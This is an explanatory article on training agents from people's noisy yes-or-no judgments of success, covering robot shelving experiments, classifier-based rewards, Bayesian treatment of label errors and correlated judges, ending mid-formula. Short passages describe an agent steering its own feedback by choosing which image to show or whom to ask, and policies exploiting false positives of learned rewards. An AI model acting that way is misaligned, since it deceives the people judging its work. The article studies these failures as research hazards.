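# Learning from human approval of goal attainment under noisy feedback

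## What does it mean to learn from human approval of a result?

Learning from human approval of goal attainment is a way of training an agent when nobody has written its goal as a program. The agent, which may be a robot's control software or a coding assistant, produces a result and shows it to a person, who says yes or no to whether it counts as success. Over many answers, the agent estimates what the person wants and practises bringing it about. The feedback is noisy if some of the answers are wrong.

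The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more of it. Atari games provide such a number because they keep score, but tasks like answering email or running a business don't. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the objective of such tasks is available only through the intentions of the person who sets them, so the agent has to learn it from that person.

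### A robot, a book and a shelf

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to put a book into any one of several empty slots on a shelf. The arm started from a different position each time and used only a small camera image. Before practice began, the researchers supplied 80 photographs of the book properly in place. The robot then practised for about three hours, some 19,000 time steps, and made 75 queries, each showing a person one of its camera images to label as success or failure.

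A *state* is the situation at one moment, here as the camera records it. A *goal state* is a state that meets what the person wants from the task, in this case the book standing in any slot. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions, such as which way to move the gripper given the current image. The *goal model*, g(s), is a learned function that estimates the probability that a state s is a goal state.

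1. The robot acts. It follows its current policy for a few hundred steps and stores the images, most of which show failures early on.
2. It picks one image and puts a *query*, a single question about a single result.
3. The person answers yes (an *approval*) or no (a *rejection*).
4. The robot adds the image and the answer to its examples and retrains the goal model, so that g rises for images that resemble approved ones and falls for images that resemble rejected ones.
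5. It adjusts its policy. In the simplest version, the reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of g(s). A state with g = 0.9 earns about −0.1 and a state with g = 0.01 earns about −4.6, so training pushes the policy toward states that the goal model rates as likely successes.
6. It goes back to acting, or asks again.

Singh and colleagues fixed the last step in advance, querying once every 250 time steps. An agent can instead decide case by case by comparing g(s) with a *confidence threshold*, the probability of success above which it acts, stops or counts the task as done.

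The goal model is needed because people are too slow to judge every step. The robot needed a reward at each of its 19,000 steps, and the person judged fewer than half a percent of them. The goal model estimated the person's judgment for the rest. This saves a lot of labour, but it also means that for nearly all of its practice the robot is trained on estimates of what the person would say. Leike and colleagues saw a further benefit in keeping the goal model separate from the policy, because people can then examine what the agent is aiming for independently of how well it achieves it.

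Some systems use the answers differently. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry and make espresso with a success-or-failure label on each whole attempt. The label sets the reward, and a second network learns to predict, at any moment of an attempt, how many steps remain before success. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) trained robots to imitate the attempts that operators had marked as successes. They used failed attempts only to identify which parts of the successful ones to train on more. In both systems, the success-or-failure label still determines what the policy learns to repeat.

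### When the answer is wrong

A person's wants define the goal state, but the person can still misjudge whether it has been reached, because their answer depends on what they notice. Suppose the book is balanced on the front edge of the shelf, about to fall, and is photographed from the side. The owner glances at the photograph and says yes, but would have said no if they had been standing in front of the shelf.

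Two numbers describe how often this happens:

- the *false approval rate*, a = P(yes | the state is not a goal state)
- the *false rejection rate*, m = P(no | the state is a goal state)

From them comes a third, the *label informativeness*:

J = 1 − a − m

J is the rate at which the owner approves successes, 1 − m, minus the rate at which the owner approves failures, a. If the owner approves 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, then a = 0.1, m = 0.2 and J = 0.7. J is 1 when the answers are perfect and 0 when they are coin flips. An owner who approves everything also gives J = 0, because m = 0 and a = 1, and the robot learns nothing from the answers. If J is negative, the answers mislead on average, as they would if the owner had misread the question as "did this go wrong?"

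The share of approvals is therefore a poor estimate of the share of successes. If a fraction q of the results shown are goal states, the expected share of approvals is a + Jq. With the numbers above, this ranges from 10% for a robot that never shelves the book to 80% for one that always does.

Statisticians have long used J, under the name of Youden's index, to rate medical tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, applied it to training language models. Their experiments used programming tasks, with labels that came from automatic checks with added errors, not from people. In their mathematical model, the policy improves when J is above zero, has no direction when J is zero, and gets steadily worse when J is below zero. However, J doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common. An owner who approves 30% of failures but never rejects a success has J = 0.7, and so does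 an owner who rejects 30% of successes but never approves a failure, yet the two may teach a robot rather different habits.

### Why ask for a yes or no?

People can often recognise success more easily than they can define or produce it, which is the main reason to learn from human approval. A programmed test for "the book is on the shelf" has to locate the book and the shelf in raw pixels, which is much of what the robot was going to learn anyway. The usual alternative is extra hardware, with a different setup for each new task. Singh and colleagues mention earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track liquids and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open.

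Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If this holds, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. They also don't have to work out which of an agent's several hundred movements determined whether it shelved or dropped a book, because the training algorithm does that.

A yes or no is also easier to give than a score, according to *FRESH* (2020), a method for training agents with human feedback. It lets people answer "not sure" too, which seems wise because forcing a choice would make unsure answers indistinguishable from confident ones.

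Recent robot results suggest that yes-or-no feedback can improve a policy that already works most of the time. In the fleet experiments of Yu and colleagues, human demonstrations and corrections first produced such a policy for packaging phones. Then 96 robots practised the task while operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

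The assumption that checking a result is easier than producing it fails for some tasks. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) argues more broadly that for coding agents the relation has reversed, so that producing a sophisticated candidate solution is now easier than verifying it reliably. They add that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes what they left out. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because tasks differ in how easily a person can check the result. A person can see at a glance that a book is on a shelf but cannot tell by looking whether a large change to a payment system is correct. The method's suitability for a task therefore depends on how much of the result a person can take in.

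### Approving results and approving actions

Demonstrations, the most familiar alternative, show the agent what to do at each step. A person steers the robot's arm by remote control or moves it by hand, and the robot imitates the motion. Demonstrations provide far more information per minute than a yes or no, but they take skill and effort. Amin and colleagues also note that a policy that only imitates can at best match the demonstrations.

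Another option is to show the person two results and ask which is better. Comparisons help when success comes in degrees. A book on the floor beside the shelf is closer to the goal than one across the room, and rejecting both would hide that difference. But a comparison doesn't show whether either result was good enough, so the robot can't learn from comparisons alone when to stop. Singh and colleagues observe that early in training both results may be equally bad, which makes choosing between them harder than simply rejecting a result.

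*FRESH* distinguishes approving a result from approving an action. When people give feedback on an action, they rate how good it was for the situation the agent was in, however bad that situation was, whereas feedback on a state is a rating of the situation itself. For example, a robot that has dropped a book and is reaching down to pick it up is taking a good action in a bad state.

People can also approve an action before it happens, and their approval then means something different. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a code editor that displays a proposed edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has asked users for permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of those permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans.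 A user who permits a command is predicting how it will turn out or, as Anthropic suspects in many cases, clicking through by habit, so the 97% is not a success rate. Someone who approves a result has at least had the chance to look at what happened, but rejecting a result comes too late to prevent any damage the action caused.

### From proposals to coding agents

In the 2010s the idea existed mostly as proposals, including approval-directed agents, which would choose whatever action a human overseer would rate highest, and the research programme that Leike and colleagues set out in 2018. The bookshelf robot followed in 2019. By late 2025 Amin and colleagues had robots making espresso for 13 hours straight after training that included outcome labels, and by 2026 developers were training coding agents on the replies of working programmers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving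 Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes the code editor, retrains its agent on users' responses as often as every five hours. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 working sessions between senior engineers and a coding assistant and had a language model read each reply for signs of approval. Engineers implicitly approve a result when they accept it and move on to a new requirement, and implicitly reject it when they describe the same requirement again in other words. The model labelled 3.5% of the replies positive, 20.0% negative and 76.6% neutral. Training with these labels produced a model that solved 59.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from repairs to real software, compared with 54.2% after training on the same conversations without the labels.

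Nobody in those sessions was answering a query, so a label can be wrong because the engineer misjudged the code or because the language model misinterpreted the engineer.

### Three ways an answer can go astray

A *mistaken answer* is a wrong answer from a person who is trying to report accurately whether the goal was reached. The error may be random, as when the person presses the wrong button, or systematic, as when a side view makes a teetering book look stable.

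A *shaped answer* is one that a person gives partly to steer the robot's behavior. The owner may approve a near miss in the first hour to encourage the robot, or reject a properly shelved book because the robot took too long. The robot then draws the wrong conclusion, even though the owner saw the photograph clearly, because it treats every answer as a report about the shelf.

Finally, the agent may have influenced the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives the example of a child who is deciding between banking and medicine and treats the first answer from either parent as final. If the parents would answer differently, the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask. A robot has some of the same freedom if it controls which photograph it shows or where the book sits relative to the camera. The error rates a and m then depend on the robot's policy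 as well as on the person.

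## How does an agent turn yes-or-no answers into a model of its goal?

The bookshelf robot's goal model was a *classifier*, a neural network that sorts inputs into categories, here success and failure. It took an 84-by-84-pixel colour image and output g(s), the estimated probability of success.

Training starts from images with labels, y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure. For each image the training program computes a penalty called the cross-entropy:

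L = −[y log g(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − g(s))]

If an image is labeled 1, only the first term counts. The penalty is then 0.11 when the network outputs 0.9 and 2.3 when it outputs 0.1. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole set many times. The average penalty is lowest when g(s) equals the share of images like s that are labeled 1. So the network estimates the probability of a *yes*, which equals the probability of success only if the labels are right.

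The reward is then log g(s). *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason for the logarithm. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a robot that maximises the sum of log g(s) over an attempt maximises the probability that success holds at every step. In practice, that means reaching the goal early and staying there. The paper also derives a version that requires success only at least once. In a simulated task with hand-written success probabilities, a running robot came within 0.97 of its target at the closest point under the "at least once" version and within 2.01 under the "every step" version, although its average distance was nearly the same under both. The robot's behavior therefore depends on how the designer chooses to combine the probabilities over time, as well as on the goal model.

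The logarithm also helps a robot that is far from success, because raising g from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. This works only if g rises gradually, but neural networks tend to jump from "no" to "yes". Singh and colleagues smoothed theirs with a technique called mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, so an image made of 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7. In simulation, this helped a lot with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt performance at pushing a mug.

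### Why a fixed classifier fails

The obvious procedure, which is to train the classifier first and freeze it before the robot practises, can reinforce failures. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one failure image in a thousand. A robot that practises for 19,000 steps, nearly all of them failures at first, will come across about 19 such images by accident. Each earns the robot almost as much reward as a real success, and real successes are still rare, so the false ones are probably the main source of high reward the robot has found. Training then makes the actions that led to them more common.

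During practice, the robot also encounters situations that the training images never covered. For example, the gripper might block the camera's view of the book. The classifier has no examples of these situations to keep g low, so if g happens to be high, the policy will return to them. The classifier's accuracy on its original images is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy once a policy is searching for high scores.

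Fu and colleagues tested this in simulation, using a fixed classifier that learned to tell success states from states that a randomly moving robot had visited. A four-legged "ant" that had to crawl to a point 3 metres away finished an average of 2.71 metres from the goal under one version of the reward and 3.93 metres under the other, further away than it started. According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed classifier avoids the problem only if its failure examples cover the whole range of possible states, which nobody can supply for camera images.

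### Asking about the likeliest success

Singh and colleagues instead had the robot ask about doubtful states during practice. They called the method reinforcement learning with active queries, or RAQ. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Train the classifier g on a starting set D of labelled images.
2. Run the current policy and store every transition (the state, the action and the next state) in a memory called the replay buffer.
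3. Draw past transitions from the buffer and compute the reward log g(s) for each.
4. Use these rewards to update the policy, along with a second network that predicts future reward. The update rule is soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also favours some randomness in the robot's actions.
5. At fixed intervals, take all the states since the last query and pick the one with the highest g.
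6. Show it to the person. Add the image to D with the label 1 for a yes or 0 for a no.
7. Train g further on the enlarged set and return to step 2, until the policy stops improving or the budget of queries runs out.

Step 3 matters because the program recomputes rewards each time it draws a memory. One "no" therefore lowers the reward for every stored state that resembles the rejected one, including states from an hour ago.

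Step 5 is unusual because it asks about the state with the highest rating. A common rule in active learning, the study of which examples a program should ask people to label, is to ask about the example whose label is least certain. Given three images with g at 0.02, 0.5 and 0.97, that rule picks the middle one, and RAQ picks the last. Singh and colleagues found that the uncertainty rule didn't work very well. Their explanation is that the robot needs a classifier without false positives (failures rated as successes), not one that is accurate everywhere, because training pushes the policy toward false positives. Only a state with a high rating can be a false positive, so a "no" to the 0.97 image removes a reward that training would otherwise have pushed the policy toward. A "yes" is useful too, because successes are much rarer than failures.

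The rule can also miss successes. If the robot shelves the book in an unfamiliar way and g is low, the image won't be the highest-rated one, so nobody will be asked about it. The range of images classified as successes can therefore expand only from those the classifier already rates highly.

### Treating the robot's own states as failures

RAQ uses very little of what the robot sees. VICE (variational inverse control with events), an earlier method that Fu and colleagues introduced in the paper described above, uses all of it and makes no queries.

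VICE begins with a person's examples of success and no examples of failure. In each round, the robot acts, and the classifier learns to distinguish the person's examples from the states the robot has just visited. The policy then trains on rewards from the updated classifier. If the policy reaches a state that the classifier mistakes for success, that state becomes a negative example in the next round, and the classifier learns to stop rewarding it.

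But some of the robot's own states will be real successes, at least later on, and VICE labels those as failures too. It is not obvious why this doesn't ruin the training. Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of images from both sources. The best estimate it can give for a certain kind of image is

e / (e + p)

where e is how common such images are among the examples and p is how common they are among the robot's states. An image with the gripper blocking the view never occurs in the examples, so e = 0 and the estimate goes to 0 however often the robot visits. Say that a certain view of a well-shelved book makes up 20% of the examples and 5% of the robot's states. The estimate is 0.8. As the robot improves and p climbs to 20%, the estimate sinks to 0.5, but it stays well above that of the blocked view. The full method also corrects for the sinking. Its classifier has the form

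D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the policy's own probability of taking action a in state s. The network learns only f, and f approaches the log-probability of success as training converges.

In the ant task, VICE reduced the final distance to 0.64 and 0.62 under the two versions of the reward. Training on the true success signal did worse, at 1.61 and 1.01, because that signal is zero outside the goal region, so a robot far away learns nothing from it.

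VICE needs many examples of success because nothing is added to its success set during training. If the set is small, the network may memorise it and reject any success that looks different. Fu and colleagues used 500 success states for the ant, 1,000 for a maze and 10,000 for an arm pushing a cylinder. VICE also needed millions of time steps because it learned only from fresh experience. Singh and colleagues adapted it to learn from the replay buffer as well, and to accept photographs as examples without the accompanying actions.

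VICE-RAQ combines VICE with RAQ. It treats all visited states as negative examples, and the robot occasionally asks a person about the highest-rated one. If the person approves, the image of that state joins the success examples, and otherwise it remains a negative example.

The two kinds of wrong answer therefore have very unequal effects. A false rejection deprives the robot of one success example, while a false approval puts a failure among the success examples, and the algorithm never removes it. The query rule makes this worse because the robot asks about the image the classifier already rated highest. In plain RAQ, both kinds of mistake enter the data, but in VICE-RAQ the false approval rate a should matter a good deal more than the false rejection rate m. Singh and colleagues treated the person's answers as correct and did not test this.

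### How well it worked on a robot

Singh and colleagues compared four methods on three tasks, each with 80 example photographs of success. Only RAQ and VICE-RAQ used the queries. The percentages are success rates over 10 trials.

| Task | Practice time | Queries | Fixed classifier | RAQ | VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | about 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
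| Drape a cloth over a box | about 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | about 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, so the gap between 60% and 100% could partly be luck, but the gap between 0% and 100% is too large for luck to explain. The fixed classifier failed at every task, and neither queries nor VICE alone was enough for all three. In simulations with five runs per method, VICE-RAQ also did best or tied for best on each task, while RAQ and VICE succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

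The bookshelf task also shows that a classifier can represent a goal that can be met in several ways. Any slot counted as success, so the robot usually chose the one nearest to where it started. If its goal had been a single photograph, it would have gone for the same slot every time.

### What robot systems do now

These results are from 2018 and 2019, and few real-robot systems of 2025 and 2026 work quite this way. Many of the newer systems build on HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect about 200 success images and 1,000 failure images, and a classifier trained on these gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The researchers add examples where they notice the classifier making mistakes, and its accuracy typically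 exceeds 95%. During practice the person takes over the controls when the robot gets stuck, rather than answering questions, and the robot learns from the correction. The trained policies succeeded at every task, including inserting memory cards and assembling furniture, while policies trained to imitate people had an average success rate of 49.7%.

Luo and colleagues also trained their classifier in advance, the approach that failed for Singh and colleagues. They changed several things at once, so it's hard to say which change made it work. Judging from the setup, I think the 20 to 30 demonstrations and the corrections matter most, because they lead the policy to real successes before it has had time to find outcomes that the classifier wrongly labels as successes.

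This method is still in use. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks and gives the reward when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses software to make some of the interventions, which cut human interventions by 57% relative to HIL-SERL and raised average success by 8.6% over five tasks.

In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a frozen classifier can become unreliable when the surroundings change. Their robot learned to push candy while the scene changed twice. By the end, the frozen classifier agreed with the human labels about 46% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A second classifier, which kept learning from the person's confirmations during practice, reached about 96%. It triggered a reward when it gave a probability of success above 0.95 on two frames in a row, but even then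 its predictions were never used as success labels, so it could not learn from its own mistaken predictions of success. These figures come from a single run and measure agreement with the confirmations, which can miss real successes.

Amin and colleagues use a network that predicts how many steps remain before success, rather than a classifier of single images. This lets them go from one label per attempt to a rating of each action, which counts as good if the predicted outlook improves by more than a set amount. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text tag marking which it is, and then runs with the tag set to "positive".

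Other groups have replaced the classifier for each task with a general model that takes a video and a written instruction. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The strongest evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter them. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable and tracked progress through an attempt more closely than whether the task's conditions were met. None of the models indicated when the camera had missed the decisive view. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. Policies can still drift toward such errors, as *CriticHack* (2026) shows for frozen learned rewards.

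### Using the answers only to guide exploration

All of these systems use judgments of success to define what the policy is trained to pursue, so a wrong judgment can become part of the robot's goal. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) proposed separating the judgments from the policy's training. In its method, HuGE (human guided exploration), people's answers influence where the robot explores, and the policy learns from what happened there.

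The person sees two states and says which is closer to a given goal. From many such answers a network learns an estimated distance d(s) for each state, using a standard model of choice in which

P(the person picks s₁) = exp(−d(s₁)) / (exp(−d(s₁)) + exp(−d(s₂)))

With distances of 1 and 3, the person should pick the nearer state 88% of the time. The robot then chooses a state it has already visited, a "breadcrumb", with probability proportional to exp(−α d(s)). It travels there and moves at random for a while to discover new states. α sets how much the answers influence this choice. At α = 0, the robot ignores them and picks evenly among the visited states.

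The policy learns through *hindsight relabelling*, which treats the state the robot reached as the goal of the actions that led there. If the robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall, the policy learns to imitate its recorded actions as a way to reach the hall. This step uses no human answers, so if people wrongly point the robot toward the hall, it wastes time there but still learns a correct route to the hall.

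Torne and colleagues tried this with 109 volunteers in 13 countries, most of whom answered for under two minutes. The volunteers gave 2,678 labels for a simulated robot arm that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in order. The robot learned the task, and did better than with 1,670 labels from four annotators. This shows that brief, uncoordinated answers from non-experts can be enough. It doesn't show that variety among annotators helps, because the larger group also supplied 60% more labels.

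In the noise tests, a program provided the labels instead of people. It compared distances to the goal in a simulated building with four rooms, and the researchers added random noise to the distances before each comparison. With noise of size 1, on a route that began about 1.6 units from the goal, the learned distances pointed to three places, only one of which was the goal. The robot explored all three and still learned to reach the goal, though it took longer. A policy trained to maximise the same estimates could have got stuck at one of the wrong places.

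HuGE also ran on a real robot arm, with about 130 comparisons for moving objects and 150 for drawing the letter U. Both runs started from five human demonstrations, because learning without them would have taken too long.

To get this protection, HuGE needs the goal in advance, as a position or an image, and people's answers only help the robot reach it. To use HuGE on the bookshelf task, where any empty slot will do and the robot has to learn that from the person, someone would first have to choose a slot.

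## How much does a noisy answer tell the agent?

When a person's answers define the goal, the agent needs to know how much to trust each one. Suppose the bookshelf robot shows its owner a photograph and the owner says yes. The probability that the book is on the shelf depends on the owner's two error rates and on how likely success was beforehand.

If 20 in every 100 photographs like this one show a properly shelved book and a = m = 0.1, the owner approves 18 of those 20 and mistakenly approves 8 of the other 80. So 18 of the 26 approved photographs show a success, and one approval raises the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.69.

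The general rule is simplest in terms of *odds*, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A goal state gets a yes with probability 1 − m and any other state gets one with probability a. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives

odds after a yes = odds before × (1 − m)/a

odds after a no = odds before × m/(1 − a)

A probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. With a = m = 0.1, each yes multiplies the odds by 9, so one yes raises them to 2.25 (a probability of 0.69) and two independent ones raise them to 20.25 (0.95). If the owner is more lenient, with a = 0.3 and m = 0.1, each yes multiplies the odds by only 3. Reaching 0.95 then takes four independent yeses instead of two, with the probability rising from 0.2 to 0.43, 0.69, 0.87 and 0.95.

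Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, rearranged the same rule for medical screening, to find how many positive results in a row bring a patient's probability of disease from p up to a target ρ:

n = ln[ρ(1 − p) / (p(1 − ρ))] / ln[(1 − m)/a], rounded up

This gives 1.97 for the careful owner, which rounds up to two yes answers, and 3.94 for the lenient one, which rounds up to four. The number also depends on the starting probability. Early in practice, perhaps only 2% of photographs show a success, and then even the careful owner has to say yes four times before the probability passes 0.95.

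A yes and a no from the same person can carry very different weight, as the table shows for a starting probability of 0.2.

| Owner | a | m | J | After one yes | After one no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Lenient | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Never rejects a success | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Never approves a failure | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.07 |

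The last two owners have the same label informativeness, J = 0.7, but the conclusive answer is a no from one and a yes from the other. The multiplier for a yes is 1 + J/a, which equals 1 when J = 0, so answers with J = 0 carry no information.

All of this assumes that the robot has the right values for a and m. In practice, it has to estimate them, for example by comparing several judges.

### When the same mistake repeats

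Multiplying by 9 twice is correct only if the second answer is independent evidence. Balayla warns that repeating a test under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person interpreting it, may not give an independent result.

Suppose the owner approves every properly shelved book and rejects nine failures in ten, because they are obvious. The tenth failure is the teetering book photographed from the side, which looks fine every time the owner looks. Here a = 0.1 and m = 0, so the first yes multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.71. A robot that treated further answers as independent would calculate 0.96 after the second yes and 0.996 after the third. But any photograph that gets one yes from this owner will get a yes every time, so the correct probability is still 0.71 after a hundred yeses.

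If c is the share of non-goal states that look right in every answer, then no number of yeses can lift the probability above

p / (p + (1 − p)c)

With p = 0.2, repeated yeses can reach 0.95 only if c is below about 0.013, or one failure in 76. Reducing the owner's random errors doesn't change this limit, because repetition already averages them out.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that agreement can even count against a conclusion. They modelled police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, figures they took from earlier experiments. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses brings the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few witnesses the probability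 falls, because a fair line-up rarely produces a long run of agreement and a biased one often does. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The bookshelf probability levels off instead of falling only because that owner approves every real success. If the owner sometimes rejected real successes but always approved the teetering books, a long run of yeses would count against success there too.

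Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, studied the same problem in checking labels for AI training data. They call it *aliasing*, which occurs when a check cannot separate two explanations because each possible outcome is as likely under one as under the other. For example, "the book is on the shelf" and "the book looks as if it is on the shelf" both predict a yes to the same photograph. The researchers prove that a system can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if it treats such answers as independent. Their system jointly tracks the probabilities that the label is right and that a shared bias is affecting the answers, then compares the available checks by cost and by what they could reveal. Under some conditions, asking for a new label from scratch can resolve a doubt that no number of reviews of the old label could. Where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable,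 joint tracking had a modest benefit, cutting the expected cost of errors and checks by 4.65% on average compared with tracking the two probabilities separately.

So asking again helps only if something about the question, the view or the judge changes. For a robot, the view is often the easiest to change. If a photograph from the front exposes nine in ten of the teetering books, c drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and a yes to each view gives 0.96. A more pointed question, such as whether the whole base of the book is resting on the shelf, might also lower c by drawing the owner's attention to what the first question left out.

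The same person's judgments can vary slightly from day to day. *Measuring the crowd within again*, a replication study, describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people to answer eight general-knowledge questions and then, unexpectedly, to guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger when the second guess came three weeks later. But averaging their own guesses may not help practised judges. In an experiment by Fiechter and Kornell (2021), reported in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, people estimated how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. Untrained people gained from averaging their own repeated estimates. After 12 practice trials with feedback, they were much more accurate but gave nearly the same number each time, so only averaging across people still helped.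 Both experiments used numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions can cancel, and yes-or-no answers leave less room for that.

A different judge only helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. The evidence on this comes mostly from language models used as judges, not from people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

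k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.39, nine judges were worth 2.2, and adding more judges of the same sort could never bring this above 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The same measure for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 over three sets of questions, so people's errors overlapped less, although a human majority had also defined the right answers.

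The overlap may be worst where a second opinion is most needed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models re-marked 84 cases that a separate scoring model had got wrong with high confidence. They gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The bookshelf robot is in a similar position because it asks about the image its goal model already rates highest. If the owner and the goal model both judge by how the book looks from the side, the owner's yes adds little information.

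### Counting approvals

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, built the odds update into a learning agent. In their setting the feedback is about actions instead of results, with a label of "right" or "wrong" after a move, but the arithmetic carries over. For each action in each situation, the agent keeps a count Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The designer also supplies a consistency C, the assumed probability that a label is correct. The probability that the action is a best one is then

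C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This is the odds update with a starting probability of one half and equal error rates, a = m = 1 − C. Each "right" label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same factor. With C = 0.8, the factor is 4. After three "right" labels and one "wrong" for an action, Δ = 2, the odds are 16 and the probability is 0.94.

Keeping only the difference works only if the two error rates are equal. Twelve "right" and ten "wrong" labels also give Δ = 2, and so again a 0.94 probability that the action was good. But suppose the labels come from the lenient owner, with a = 0.3 and m = 0.1, who is also right 80% of the time on average if good and bad actions are equally common. This owner would approve a good action about 20 times out of 22, so ten rejections are strong evidence that the action was bad. The full update gives a probability of about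 0.002 that it was good.

A wrong value of C makes the agent trust the labels too little or too much. For the same Δ = 2, assuming C = 0.55 gives a probability of 0.60, and assuming 0.95 gives 0.997. Griffith and colleagues tested this in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program in place of people to label half of the moves, with 80% accuracy. An agent that assumed 0.55 learned about as slowly as one with no labels, while an agent that assumed the labels were perfect did well. They recommend erring slightly on the high side, but warn that too high a value can lead to a worse policy when labels are rare.

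I would be cautious about applying that advice to a robot that learns its goal from a person. The game-playing agents also learned from the game's score. They multiplied the probabilities learned from the score by those learned from the labels, so the score could eventually correct misplaced trust in the labels. The bookshelf robot has no such score. The program's errors were also random, so they tended to cancel out as labels accumulated.

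Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method on Pac-Man with 26 people, assuming C = 0.7. Agents that learned from people's labels averaged 462 and 413 points on two boards. Agents with a simulated teacher averaged 444 and 372, and agents with no teacher averaged 426 and 354. The simulated teacher was meant to be perfect, but it knew only one winning strategy and falsely rejected moves that belonged to others, while people accepted several ways to win. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that treating labels as independent is an approximation, since a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again.

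### How many queries are enough?

Policy Shaping keeps a separate count for every action in every situation, so a label on one situation has no effect on the others. This works on a five-by-five grid, but a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so it has to generalise from the images a person has judged to the rest.

Kong and Yang (2022), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved how many noisy yes-or-no answers are sufficient for this. Their agent works as follows:

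1. It explores without any goal, earning a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and stores every situation and action.
2. From this store it picks a batch of examples to ask about. Each time it takes the example on which the models still in play disagree most, given the examples already in the batch.
3. A person labels the whole batch as good or bad. None of the choices depend on earlier answers, so the person can do this in one sitting.
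4. The agent fits a model f to the answers and gives a reward of 1 wherever f is above one half, and 0 elsewhere.
5. It works out a policy from the stored experience and the learned reward, without further practice.

The proof needs three assumptions about the person. First, the answer for an example z is an independent random draw that comes out "good" with probability f\*(z). Second, the function f\* belongs to a family F that the designer specified in advance, such as all weighted sums of d known features. Third, f\*(z) always differs from ½ by more than a margin γ, which the paper writes as Δ. This means the error rates a and m must both be below ½ − γ for every example. An expert who is right at least 80% of the time on every example has a margin of about 0.3.

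Under these assumptions, with high probability, the agent ends up with a nearly optimal policy after at most

Õ(H · dim(F)² / γ²)

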